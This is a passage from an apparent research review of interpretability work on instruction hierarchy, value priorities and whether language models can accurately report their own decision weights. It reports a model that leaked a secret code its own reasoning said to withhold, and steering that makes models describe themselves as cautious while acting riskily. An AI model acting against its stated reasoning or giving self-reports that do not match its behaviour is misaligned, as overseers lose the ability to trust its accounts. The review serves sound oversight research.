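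A model's actions can also contradict its written reasoning. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) examined cases where newer reasoning models violated the hierarchy. In most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on safety tasks, the model had correctly identified in its reasoning which instruction should take priority. In one example from these tasks, it wrote in its reasoning that the reply must not contain a secret access code, then included the code in the reply.

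### Social authority and the system role

In an earlier study of Llama 3.1 8B, *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) tried to use social authority to strengthen the authority of system instructions. The study compared system-user conflicts with conflicts inside a single user message, where the competing instructions came from a CEO and an intern, the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority of professionals. Earlier work had found that models defer to these social cues much more than to the system role.

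Probes predicted which instruction Llama would follow with an AUROC above 0.89 in every setting. The probe directions for the three social conflicts were similar, but the direction for system-user conflicts was nearly at right angles to all three. Llama apparently has no single direction that encodes which instruction it will follow across every kind of authority.

Zeng also estimated how much the words of each instruction contributed to the logit of the reply's first token. The system instruction contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of prompts, while the majority's instruction contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71%. The sizes of these contributions could show how close each conflict was. However, Zeng expressed each contribution as a share of their sum, which is misleading when one is positive and the other negative, as in about a quarter of system-user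 prompts. For example, contributions of 3 and −2 give the first instruction a share of 3, while contributions of 3 and −2.9 give it a share of 30, though the contributions themselves have changed little. The difference between the contributions would be a steadier measure, since it only rises from 5 to 5.9.

To create a steering vector, Zeng subtracted the average activations on system-user prompts from the average on majority-minority prompts, hoping that the result would make Llama follow the system message more. When the system message required at least ten uses of the word "like" and the user message required fewer than two, strong steering produced 20 uses. When the two requirements were swapped, steering at the same strength produced 339, violating the system message's limit. On a question about China's capital, steering shortened the answer whether the request for brevity was in the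 system message or the user message.

Zeng concludes that the direction strengthens instruction-following, whoever gives the instruction. The evidence is weak because it comes from a few prompts, some of the steered text was incoherent, and random directions had some of the same effects. A simpler explanation is that steering favours certain styles of output. Zeng's direction also contrasts two kinds of prompt, so it includes everything that differs between them. Balp-Straffon and colleagues contrasted two outcomes within the same kind of prompt, which is a better way to isolate what determines which instruction the model follows.

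### From who wins to by how much

The probes in both studies learned only which instruction won. In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' study, about two thirds of the checkers first score a reply between 0 and 1 (for how many numbers it contains, for instance), but the team then picked a cut-off that turned each score into a win or a loss.

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five models two opposed personas of equal authority, such as a buyer and a seller. Another model rated each reply on a scale from −2 (fully one persona) to +2 (fully the other). Of the replies that looked like compromises, 35% still leaned to one side. But how far a single reply leans is not the same as preference strength, because a model might firmly prefer a reply that leans only slightly and produce it every time.

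A researcher could test this directly by having the model answer each prompt 100 times and counting how often it follows each instruction. The probe needs to be read only once per prompt, because the activations at the end of the prompt are the same on every run. If the distance from the probe's boundary measures preference strength, prompts further from the boundary should have more lopsided counts.

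Neither high accuracy nor well-calibrated probabilities can replace this test. Suppose a probe gives each of 100 prompts a 70% chance that the model follows the system instruction. The model might follow it on every run of 70 prompts and on no run of the other 30, or it might follow it on about 70% of the runs of each prompt. The probe is equally well calibrated in both cases, but its output matches how strongly the model favors the system instruction on each prompt only in the second. In the first, the 70% reflects the probe's uncertainty about a model that makes the same choice on every run of a given prompt.

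The test needs prompts that draw closely split replies from the model. If the replies to a prompt split 70 to 30, no reading taken beforehand can predict a single reply correctly more than 70% of the time. A probe that scores 0.97 must therefore have been tested mostly on one-sided prompts. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found contested prompts, which the same model sometimes refused and sometimes fulfilled when only the random seed or temperature changed.

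No published study appears to have compared a probe's distance with repeated samples of the same conflict. The closest experiment is in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), which measured how strongly gpt-oss-20b represented text as coming from the system or from the user. On 160 prompts, the ratio of the two measurements predicted which instruction the model would follow with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for a prediction based on the number of tokens. The ratio is a graded measure, but the outcome it predicted was again binary.

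Laddha and colleagues came closer to measuring degree, but only in behaviour. They estimated a strength for each instruction source from conflicts between two sources, then used these strengths to predict the outcomes of conflicts among three or five. The predictions were better than those based only on the order of the instructions in 10 of 14 configurations of Qwen 3.5 and in both gpt-oss models, but in only 3 of 10 configurations of Qwen 3. Accounting for whether an instruction came before or after the task improved the predictions in every configuration, so a source's strength is not fixed across prompts.

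One of Balp-Straffon's steering results already counts against treating distance along their direction as a common scale. Besides adding a fixed push, they tried setting the reading to a chosen value T, whatever it had been before:

h → h + (T − v·h)v

where h is the residual stream and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. If the reading were preference strength, setting it to the same value should produce similar compliance in every conflict. This method gave almost the same results as the fixed push, under which some combinations stayed near zero and others passed 90%. The same value along this direction therefore goes with very different chances that the system message wins.

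## Priority margins between values such as honesty and helpfulness

A program can check whether a reply is in JSON, but it takes a judge to decide whether a reply puts honesty ahead of helpfulness. Ten values make 45 pairs, so fitting a separate probe to each pair would require a judge's labels for all 45. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, tried to avoid this by giving each value its own number. The difference between two values' numbers then helps predict which one a reply will preserve, even if the researchers have no labels for that pair.

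### One request under two opposite rules

In one of Che and Wu's requests, the user asks for help knocking down a wasp nest above their front door that night. Full instructions would be useful but risky, so helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness. The system message contains one of two rules: protect people first, even if the answer is less complete, or give the fully useful answer, even at some risk. The request is the same under both rules and names neither value. In another request, the user asks for a glowing review of a café they have not visited, which sets honesty against helpfulness.

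In some prompts the rule was a single sentence, and in others it was one clause in a "constitution", a list of 5, 11 or 26 principles, where the researchers reversed only that clause. They covered ten values: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, privacy, autonomy, fairness, wellbeing, non-manipulation, transparency and compliance with the operator's rules. The five models were Mistral 7B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and three sizes of Qwen2.5.

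Each model answered each request several times. Another model, Kimi K2.6, then scored every reply from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each of the two values, and the researchers subtracted one score from the other. A reply to the wasp request that only recommends calling a professional might score 90 for harmlessness and 30 for helpfulness, a difference of 60. A reply that gives careful, safe instructions could score 85 on both.

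### From pairs of values to a shared axis

The researchers first fitted a direction for each pair of values. They recorded the residual stream at the end of the prompt, over the first few tokens of the reply, or averaged over the whole reply. They subtracted the average for replies under the same rule from each reading, so that a probe could not score well just by recognising the rule. They then used ridge regression, as Gilg and colleagues did, to find the direction that best predicts the judged outcome.

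The directions for different pairs partly overlap. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the axis u that they have most in common. Each value then gets a loading λ, chosen so that for every pair

direction for i against j ≈ (λi − λj) × u

For a new reply, the researchers read the position z of the activations along the axis. The priority margin of value i over value j is

m_ij = (λi − λj) × z

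As with Bradley-Terry scores, only the differences between loadings matter, and each value needs a chain of measured pairs linking it to the others.

For example, take loadings of 0.4 for honesty, 0.1 for privacy and −0.5 for helpfulness:

| Conflict | Difference in loadings | Margin at z = 2 | Margin at z = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty over privacy | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Privacy over helpfulness | 0.6 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
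| Honesty over helpfulness | 0.9 | 1.8 | −1.8 |

The first two margins add up to the third, so a researcher who had measured only the two conflicts with helpfulness could predict the margin of honesty over privacy as 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6. However, margins from a linear probe always add up, regardless of how the model behaves, so only the model's replies to conflicts not used to fit the probe can test the prediction.

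When z changes sign, every margin reverses. Honesty has the highest loading, but at z = −2 it is predicted to lose to both other values. The loadings therefore describe how much each value's priority changes with z, not a fixed ranking of the model's values. At any given z, the margins also rule out the loops that the priority graph of Tang, Liu and colleagues allows.

A single axis also fixes the proportions between margins. In the example, honesty's margin over helpfulness is three times its margin over privacy in every reply. A second axis would remove this restriction. Suppose privacy also has a loading of 0.5 on a second axis, where the other two values have 0. For a reply at position 2 on both axes, honesty's margin over privacy becomes 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, while its margin over helpfulness stays at 1.8. Che and Wu tried adding axes when they had labels for the target pair, but this changed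 the AUROC by 0.017 at most.

### Predictions with and without labels

In the main test, the researchers withheld the labels for one pair, fitted the axis and loadings to the other pairs, and predicted which value each reply to the withheld conflict had preserved. The AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.81, depending on the model. They compared replies only with others under the same rule, so recognising the rule could not improve the predictions. They also left out pairs for which the rule almost determined the outcome.

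This is evidence of something shared between conflicts, because the probe had no labels for the pair of values it was tested on. But the readings came from the whole finished reply, so the probe only had to recognise which value the reply had preserved, which is easier than predicting it in advance.

The researchers did predict outcomes from the prompt alone, using labels from the target pair. Here the AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a classifier that saw only the text. That text classifier is a weak baseline because it just counts words and pairs of adjacent words. In a related test on five pairs, a predictor that knew only which rule was in force did about as well as the word counts:

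| AUROC on five pairs | Margin, prompt | Word counts, prompt | Rule only | Margin, whole reply | Word counts, whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, constitution | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, single rule | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, single rule | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

So the margin beat the best simple predictor by 0.09 to 0.14 before the reply and by about 0.05 to 0.07 after it. A strong text encoder, like the one Gilg and colleagues eventually used, might narrow the gap further because it could identify risky requests.

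The researchers also applied probes trained with explicit rules to plain requests with no rule. This check is useful because a predictor based only on the rule can do no better than 0.5 on such requests. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), a study of Qwen2.5 7B, offers a reason such probes might carry over. It compared values the model expresses by default with those it expresses when prompted to, and found neurons involved in both. Strengthening these shared neurons often increased the expression of a value more than strengthening neurons specific to one case.

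### Steering with a composed direction

Che and Wu steered Qwen2.5 7B at layer 12, pushing it first towards one value and then towards the other. They measured the swing, the difference between the average judged scores under the two pushes, on a scale from −100 to 100. A direction composed from other pairs of values, without any labels from the pair being steered, produced a swing of 42.8 points. This was nearly three quarters of the 59.0 points produced by a direction fitted to the pair itself. Random directions produced 3.2.

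Directions found for one pair of values also worked on other pairs. The researchers tried each of the ten directions on the nine other conflicts, and 86% of these combinations gave a swing of more than 10 points the expected way. The shared axis gave an average swing of 52.1 points across the ten conflicts, about the same as each conflict's own direction in the same experiment (50.4).

However, the size of the swing varied widely between pairs. Pushes of the same size, each along the pair's own direction, moved privacy against autonomy by 85.7 points but honesty against wellbeing by only 14.9. How evenly matched the two values were beforehand does not explain this difference. Harmlessness against helpfulness and honesty against wellbeing both started fairly level, at +2.9 and −11.0, but the first moved by 71.3 points.

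Steering can also change the judged scores by making replies worse. A muddled answer about the wasp nest is less helpful, which would look like a shift towards harmlessness. Average coherence, also scored by Kimi, fell from 91 out of 100 without steering to about 84 with a positive push. But negative pushes shifted replies towards helpfulness and autonomy, which a loss of quality would not explain. Those shifts were still 16 to 24 points among highly coherent replies alone.

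### Weak results between protective values

Nine of the ten original pairs have helpfulness or autonomy on one side. These two values usually favour doing what the user wants, while the opposing value usually gives a reason to hold something back. The researchers later added six pairs that set protective values against each other, such as honesty against privacy, and the method worked much less well on those pairs.

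Many of these conflicts had no clear winner. Kimi's two scores differed by at least 15 points in 81% of the Qwen models' replies on the original pairs, but in only 46% on the added pairs. The directions for the added pairs were also less similar to the shared axis, with cosine similarities of 0.01 to 0.18, compared with 0.19 to 0.45 for the original pairs.

Before collecting the new data, Che and Wu used the ten original pairs to predict the order of the loadings. They correctly predicted that non-manipulation would come above wellbeing in the two larger Qwen models. They also predicted that honesty and fairness would come above privacy, but the measured directions had the opposite order. When they resampled the requests, privacy came above honesty 88% of the time in Qwen2.5 14B and 85% in Mistral.

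The method is vulnerable here because privacy appeared in only one of the ten pairs, against autonomy. Privacy's loading is therefore autonomy's loading plus one measured difference, and any error in that difference affects every prediction about privacy. Adding the six new pairs put privacy in more pairs and improved the results, but not in every case. The next table shows how often, in 100 resamples, the loadings fitted without a pair gave the same order as that pair's own direction. Guessing would match about 50 times.

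| Pair | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Mistral 7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs (range) | 97–100 | 100 | 99–100 | 100 | 100 |
| Honesty, harmlessness | 71 | 100 | 100 | 100 | excluded |
| Non-manipulation, wellbeing | 91 | 81 | 97 | 81 | 100 |
| Honesty, privacy | 58 | 64 | 97 | 51 | excluded |
| Fairness, privacy | 39 | 55 | 89 | 56 | 67 |

The axis may mainly represent how far a reply holds back from giving the user what they asked for, which would be a simpler explanation of both the successes and the failures. Protective values would then fall towards one end, and helpfulness and autonomy towards the other. Conflicts between the two groups would be easy to predict, but differences among the protective values would be small and unstable. The model would not need a separate number for each value.

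Che and Wu tested a narrow version of this idea by comparing the axis with a direction for refusal. In Qwen2.5 7B, the two had a cosine similarity of 0.3 to 0.5, and removing the refusal direction left most of the axis's predictive power, so the axis represents more than outright refusal. But a model can also be cautious by adding warnings or leaving out the riskiest step, and their test does not rule out that the axis represents caution in this broader sense.

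Other work suggests that one axis is too few for a full set of values. Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory arranges human values around a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) made a steering direction for each of 20 of these values and compared the angles between the directions with the angles on the circle. The rank correlation between the two sets of angles was 0.51 with the best method in the pre-trained version of Qwen3.5 9B, and 0.33 in the version trained to follow instructions. A single axis cannot reproduce the circle because two directions along it can only agree or oppose each other, while values a quarter-circle apart should be at right angles.

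Abootorabi and colleagues also found that some methods of making steering directions changed the model's behaviour about as well as others, but produced directions that had almost no correlation with the circle. A direction can therefore push a model towards a value without capturing how that value relates to others. Che and Wu's steering results alone do not show that the loadings describe these relations, especially because the shared axis works about as well as each pair's own direction.

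### Whether the margin measures strength

The main results do not test whether a margin of 1.8 reflects a stronger preference than one of 0.6, because doubling the difference between two loadings would double every margin for that pair and leave the AUROC unchanged.

The size of a margin can be misleading. In Qwen2.5 14B, the loadings of honesty and privacy differed by only 0.007, so the margin between them was close to zero in every reply. Yet the axis separated the two outcomes with an AUROC of 0.93, well above the average. An auditor who took the margin's size literally would conclude that the model was almost indifferent between the two values.

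Zero does not mean indifference either. To turn a score s into a probability that value i prevails, Che and Wu fitted

log-odds = a × s + b

with a separate constant b for each rule. Because they had subtracted each rule's average from the activations, most of the rule's effect on the outcome is in b and not in the score. Suppose a is 1, and b is 2 under a rule that favours honesty and −2 under the opposite rule. The same score of 0.6 then means a 93% chance of preserving honesty under the first rule and a 20% chance under the second. The margin shows how a reply differs from the usual reply under its rule, and only part of how strongly the model favours a value.

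The evaluation also excluded replies whose two scores differed by less than 15 points, which the researchers counted as ties. These replies would be the most informative about strength of preference, because a measure of strength should give them margins near zero and give replies with lopsided scores large margins. When the researchers included more of the near ties, the AUROC fell, as one would expect if the outcomes were closer or the labels noisier.

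Another problem with using Kimi's score differences as the target is that models disagree about how strongly a text expresses a value. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several models rate the same texts from −10 (opposes the value) to 10 (supports it). The ratings had different signs in 48% of cases, and rewording the prompt changed them by 3.6 points on average. Ranking texts against one another reduced the disagreement over sign to 29%. Che and Wu rejudged 1,000 replies with a second set of instructions and got the same winner 98.6% of the time. This supports the choice of winners, but Kimi was still the judge, and the check did not cover the size of the score differences.

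As with instruction conflicts, a better target is how often the model preserves each value over many runs of the same prompt. Che and Wu already calculated how often replies broke the rule for each combination of request, rule and wording, and used these rates as a benchmark for the probe's AUROC. Comparing the rates with the margins would require more samples, because the added pairs had at most six replies per wording. With six replies, an estimate of a true 70% rate is typically off by about 19 percentage points.

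Che and Wu say that magnitudes still need to be calibrated across pairs, and they do not claim to have found the mechanism the model uses to settle conflicts. Ranking replies to one kind of conflict may be enough for an alarm, but it cannot show that a model favours honesty over helpfulness three times as much as it favours honesty over privacy.

### Relevance is not priority

Another approach is to train a separate probe for each value. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten values, such as equality, integrity and curiosity, in six open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each value, it used 720 short texts that discussed either the value or something unrelated. GPT-4o scored every word from 0 to 6 for relevance to the value, and the probes learned to predict these scores from the activations.

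In all six models, a probe trained on abstract discussions of a value also gave higher average scores to stories that illustrated the value, and to the models' analyses of dilemmas that involved it, than to material about other values. The scores are graded, but they measure how relevant a text is to a value. A request for a fake review is highly relevant to honesty whether the model refuses or writes the review, so a high score doesn't indicate which value will prevail.

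Inferring priorities from how a model treats a value in the abstract would also be risky. The CFProbe study by Zhang and colleagues compared ten models' answers to a standard values questionnaire with their responses to concrete conflicts. In the conflicts, the models gave less priority to broad ideals and more to established practices, personal agency and the welfare of people close by.

Steering in *BACH-V* affected choices. In one dilemma, Llama 3 8B had to choose between keeping a promise to help a friend prepare for an interview and staying for a meeting that could bring a promotion. It chose the meeting without steering and the promise when steered along the integrity direction. But the same kind of steering also made models detect a value where it was absent. Qwen3 8B, steered towards courage, judged a story relevant to courage even though the main character was explicitly described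 as driven by ego, not courage. Steering may work by making a value more noticeable to the model, which could change a choice without changing how much the value counts.

The researchers also report that steering left the models' judgments of abstract texts at about 50% on average, and suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors. The choice of texts may explain the lack of change. The models judged most abstract texts clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant, and steering has little visible effect on probabilities that are already close to 0 or 1, as with the nearly fixed Chinese and Japanese phrases. The researchers had removed such clear cases from the stories and dilemmas.

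### Value-sensitive attention heads

A third group, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), looked for values in attention heads, the components in each layer of a language model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, they trained a probe on every head in six models to tell good replies from bad ones on six dimensions, including honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness. In Qwen3 8B, fewer than 3% of heads reached an accuracy of 0.8 on each of those three.

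They then almost silenced the top 15% of heads for each dimension and compared the effect with silencing the same number at random. Another model judged the replies:

| Share of replies with the quality | All heads active | Random heads silenced | Value heads silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, honesty | 68% | 57% | 21% |
| Qwen3 8B, helpfulness | 80% | 80% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, honesty | 61% | 41% | 14% |
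| Llama 3.1 8B, helpfulness | 85% | 77% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, verbosity | 90% | 92% | 96% |

The heads clearly matter for honest and helpful replies, but they may not be specific to values. Silencing the coherence heads cut Llama's coherence from 79% to 22%, so losing the wrong heads can damage a reply in general. To rule this out, the researchers measured how well the models predicted ordinary text. The scores were identical to two decimal places with all heads active, with value heads silenced and with random heads silenced. That is hard to believe, because silencing random heads had cut Llama's honesty by 20 points. The silencing may not have taken effect in this test.

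The heads for different values also overlap heavily. In Qwen3 8B, the top 15% for each value is about 173 heads, and honesty and harmlessness shared 116 of them. Two unrelated sets of that size would share about 26. Within the shared heads, the directions for the two values were 87 degrees apart on average, close to a right angle, so most of these heads represent honesty and harmlessness separately rather than as opposites.

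The directions for harmlessness and helpfulness were closer together, 64 to 72 degrees apart in the four models measured, whereas the two values oppose each other in Che and Wu's conflicts. This difference probably comes from the labels. Ma and colleagues used one dataset of harmless and harmful replies and another of helpful and unhelpful ones, so a head that detects generally good replies would help with both. Neither dataset had labels for which value should take priority, and the probes' targets were yes-or-no labels, so the heads' accuracy cannot show a priority or its strength.

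The study proposes setting trade-offs between values by adding up their directions, each multiplied by a weight, and steering the heads along the total. The researchers argue mathematically that changing the weights should move a model smoothly from one balance of values to another, but their main experiments gave every value the same weight. With equal weights, Qwen3 8B became slightly more honest and helpful on one set of questions, while its harmlessness fell from 66% to 60%. The argument also assumes that few heads serve more than one value, but about two thirds of the top honesty heads in that model were also top harmlessness heads.

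## Decision weights instilled by training and reported by the model

Nobody knows how much weight Qwen2.5 gives to honesty over helpfulness, so Che and Wu could check their margins only against another model's judgments. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Self-Interpretability* by choosing the weights themselves. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to decide according to those weights, then asked the models how heavily they weighed each consideration.

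### A hundred agents with random tastes

The researchers made up 100 agents, named after characters such as Macbeth and Thor, and gave each one a single kind of choice. Macbeth always chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. An agent's options always differed on the same five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100. An option's score was

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

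where each w is a weight and each x is the attribute's value, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over its range. The agent always took the option with the higher score.

Here is one such choice, simplified to three attributes:

| Attribute and range | Weight | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area, 40–120 m² | +40 | 100 m²: 0.75 × 40 = 30 | 60 m²: 0.25 × 40 = 10 |
| Ceiling height, 2.2–3.2 m | −90 | 3.0 m: 0.8 × −90 = −72 | 2.4 m: 0.2 × −90 = −18 |
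| Walk to station, 0–20 minutes | +60 | 5 min: 0.25 × 60 = 15 | 10 min: 0.5 × 60 = 30 |
| Score | | −27 | 22 |

This Macbeth takes flat B, which is smaller, has lower ceilings and is further from the station. The training example contains the two descriptions and the answer "B", but not the weights or the 49-point margin. With the other two weights unchanged, Macbeth would choose B for any ceiling weight below about −8, so a single choice reveals little about how strongly he dislikes high ceilings. A model has to infer that from many choices, and it was trained on 50 for each agent, or 5,000 in all.

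An agent's choices can reveal only the ratios between its weights, just as they can reveal only how bad medical errors are relative to each other. This matters little here, because the largest of five random weights has an average size of 83, close to the maximum of 100.

### From choices to reports

After training, each model made 50 new choices for each agent, and the researchers fitted weights to these choices. The fitted weights correlated with the true ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers showed the models more pairs of options and asked them to report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. The researchers averaged ten reports for each agent.

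| Correlation of reported weights with fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Instilled weights, reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Instilled weights, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Instilled weights, after further training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Other agents' native weights, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Other agents' native weights, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

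Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to hate high ceilings as to like them, and the models could not use common sense to guess the weights. The near-zero correlations for the original models confirm this. The trained models also couldn't infer the weights by looking back at their choices, since they made those choices in other conversations.

The researchers further trained the models on examples of correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results. The correlations were about 0.75, close to the highest figure of about 0.80 that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights.

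These correlations do not by themselves show that the model's reports reflect the sizes of its weights as well as their signs. If the true weights are spread evenly between −100 and +100, a model that reported +50 for every liked attribute and −50 for every disliked one would reach a correlation of 0.87. With only those two values, it could reach 0.54 by getting 81% of the signs right, and 0.75 by getting 93% right. Correlating the sizes alone, among attributes whose sign the model reported correctly, would test whether the reports also reflect size.

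The training can teach a model the sizes of the weights as well as their signs. An agent with the correct signs but equal weights would disagree with the true agent on roughly one choice in six, and training on each of those choices would push the model towards the true weights. The models therefore probably encode some graded information about the weights, and their reports reflect at least part of it. After training on reports, they reported more of this information, although that training included no answers for the agents in the test.

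Researchers can also use known decision weights to test the methods they apply to unknown ones. A method that failed to recover a preference instilled by training would not deserve much trust elsewhere. Buchanan and Foster trained an open-weight model towards preset levels of risk aversion, and the risk aversion in its choices then closely matched the targets.

### Reports of native weights

The last two rows of the table come from a third experiment, which used 100 new agents and new kinds of choice. The models had no training on these agents, so when they chose a cereal for Jean Valjean, for example, their choice reflected weights they already had. Training the models to report instilled weights also made their reports of these native weights more accurate.

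Accuracy also rose for native weights, where sensible guesses should help. This suggests that the training did more than stop the models from making such guesses, which were useless for the random weights. The native result is still weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model can use the same common sense to choose a cereal and to describe what matters in one. Testing whether a model's reports predict its own native weights better than they predict another model's would show how much of the accuracy comes from knowledge specific to that model.

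Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested how accurately newer models, including GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 14B, report their native weights. The models chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most to their choice. This question is about the size of the weights, because the ratings already show which option each attribute favours.

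Weights fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones. The attribute the model named matched the one with the largest fitted contribution only 61.0% of the time. Even that figure overstates how accurately the models report their weights, because often only one or two attributes favour the chosen option. If the ratings were evenly distributed, a model that named one of these at random would match roughly half the time. Results also varied widely. GPT-5 mini with more reasoning matched in 85.2% of policy choices, while GPT-5 nano with little reasoning matched in 36.8% of software choices. Some models can evidently report which attribute weighed most, at least for some decisions.

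### A stored description or a view of the decision

Plunkett and colleagues did not examine activations, and they say their results do not show introspection. Training on Macbeth's choices could have changed how GPT-4o compares flats for Macbeth, and it could separately have stored something like the sentence "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings". If the model's reports come from the stored sentence, they are accurate but don't depend on the process that makes the decision.

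Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this problem causal bypassing. An intervention changes both an internal state and the model's report about that state, but the state doesn't cause the change in the report. They compare it to a person who has read that people judge risks by how easily examples come to mind, and who correctly says "I am doing that now" without noticing it happen. Such a report can be wrong when something changes the decision process but not the stored description. If a new prompt made the model choose flats with high ceilings for Macbeth, a model relying on the stored description would still report that he dislikes them.

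Lindsey takes a more favourable view in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), citing an experiment in which a steering vector alone made a model seek risks. The model could still describe itself as risk-seeking, and Lindsey infers that such self-descriptions come at least partly from an introspective mechanism. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) similarly found that training one very small add-on to a model was enough to make it describe its new behaviour.

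These results make it less likely that the model stores its self-description as a separate sentence, since one small change produced both the behaviour and the description. They don't rule this out, because a single vector can affect later layers in more than one way. For example, a vector that represents "risky" could make the model more likely to choose risky bets and, independently, more likely to use the word "risk-seeking" when describing itself.

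### Two conditions for introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection. First, a report must depend on the model's internal states in a way that the input alone could not explain, which the paper calls privileged access. Second, the model must represent something about its own representations, not just use them. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large could be very accurate without meeting the second condition.

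They applied these conditions to earlier experiments that others had taken as evidence of introspection. In one, the prompt contradicted facts from a model's training, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The model then had to predict which of three groups its internal state fell into, based on how strongly it held each belief. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for the true belief. A classifier given only the model's initial, unprocessed representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time. The model could therefore have succeeded without access to its later states.

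Singh and colleagues also revisited an experiment by Lindsey, in which Claude models sometimes detected that a researcher had added a concept to their activations. They added trials in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept and the activations were left unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often said that a concept had been added to their activations in these trials too. When the researchers included "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart. The models may detect that something is unusual without detecting where it came from.

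Singh and colleagues call the instilled-weights study the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. They accept that random weights and separate conversations deal well with the privileged access condition, but say that the self-representation condition remains open. That condition is stricter than measuring preference strength requires, because the reported number only has to depend on the weights that drive the choice. A stored description of those weights and a direct reading of them could both satisfy the privileged access condition.

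### Information that does not reach the report

A model can also hold information that it fails to report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a model nine numbered sentences to read and added a vector to its activations on one of them. They then asked the model which sentence it was. They also used a linear probe to try to identify the sentence from the activations at the position where the model would reply.

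| OLMo 3 32B, correct sentence (chance is 11.1%) | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens, vector added at layer 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model, vector added at layer 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model, vector added at layer 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Early in training, the information was almost perfectly readable, but the model's answers were no better than guessing. A low correlation between reported and fitted weights therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the information. High probe accuracy is also weak evidence of learning, because a probe could locate the altered sentence 31.5% of the time even in networks with random weights. The experiments used very large perturbations, four times the typical size of the activations (eight times in the random networks), and tested for the location of a disturbance rather than a preference.

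A model trained to report its internal states accurately can learn to do so without reading those states. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report quantities such as the activation of a single neuron. Ordinary training on correct values gave accurate reports on new text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value while the model was running, the reports often didn't reflect the new value, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to estimate the value from other information that usually goes with it.

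Tang and colleagues largely fixed this by also replacing the value during training and rewarding the model for reporting the replacement. The second round of training in *Self-Interpretability*, which included no such interventions, raised the correlation to about 0.75, but it may have taught GPT-4o to make better use of a stored description rather than the weights themselves.

Steering shows how far models' self-reports can diverge from their behaviour. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters while the models filled in personality questionnaires and played two games of risk. In one game, a player turns over cards for a reward until a losing card ends the round.

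Directions built from descriptions of risk-loving people changed the models' questionnaire answers by more than random directions would in 31 of 40 tests. In another 40 tests, they never changed play in the games by more than random directions would. Directions built from the models' own choices in the games changed play in all 16 tests but had weak and inconsistent effects on questionnaire answers. By combining one direction of each kind with opposite signs, the researchers could make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks. This worked in 69% to 89% of combinations, depending on the model, so a change in these models' self-reports is poor evidence of a change in their behaviour.

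### Looking inside a model with instilled weights

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the instilled-weights experiment on open-weight Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and examined the models' internals. They trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to each layer, which made the effects of training easier to locate.

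Models of every size learned to choose well, with fitted weights that correlated with the true ones at about 0.9. Only the 32B model also learned to report the weights, and it did so much later:

| Qwen3 32B | True and fitted weights | Fitted and reported weights |
|---|---|---|
| After 1,000 training steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| After 3,000 training steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

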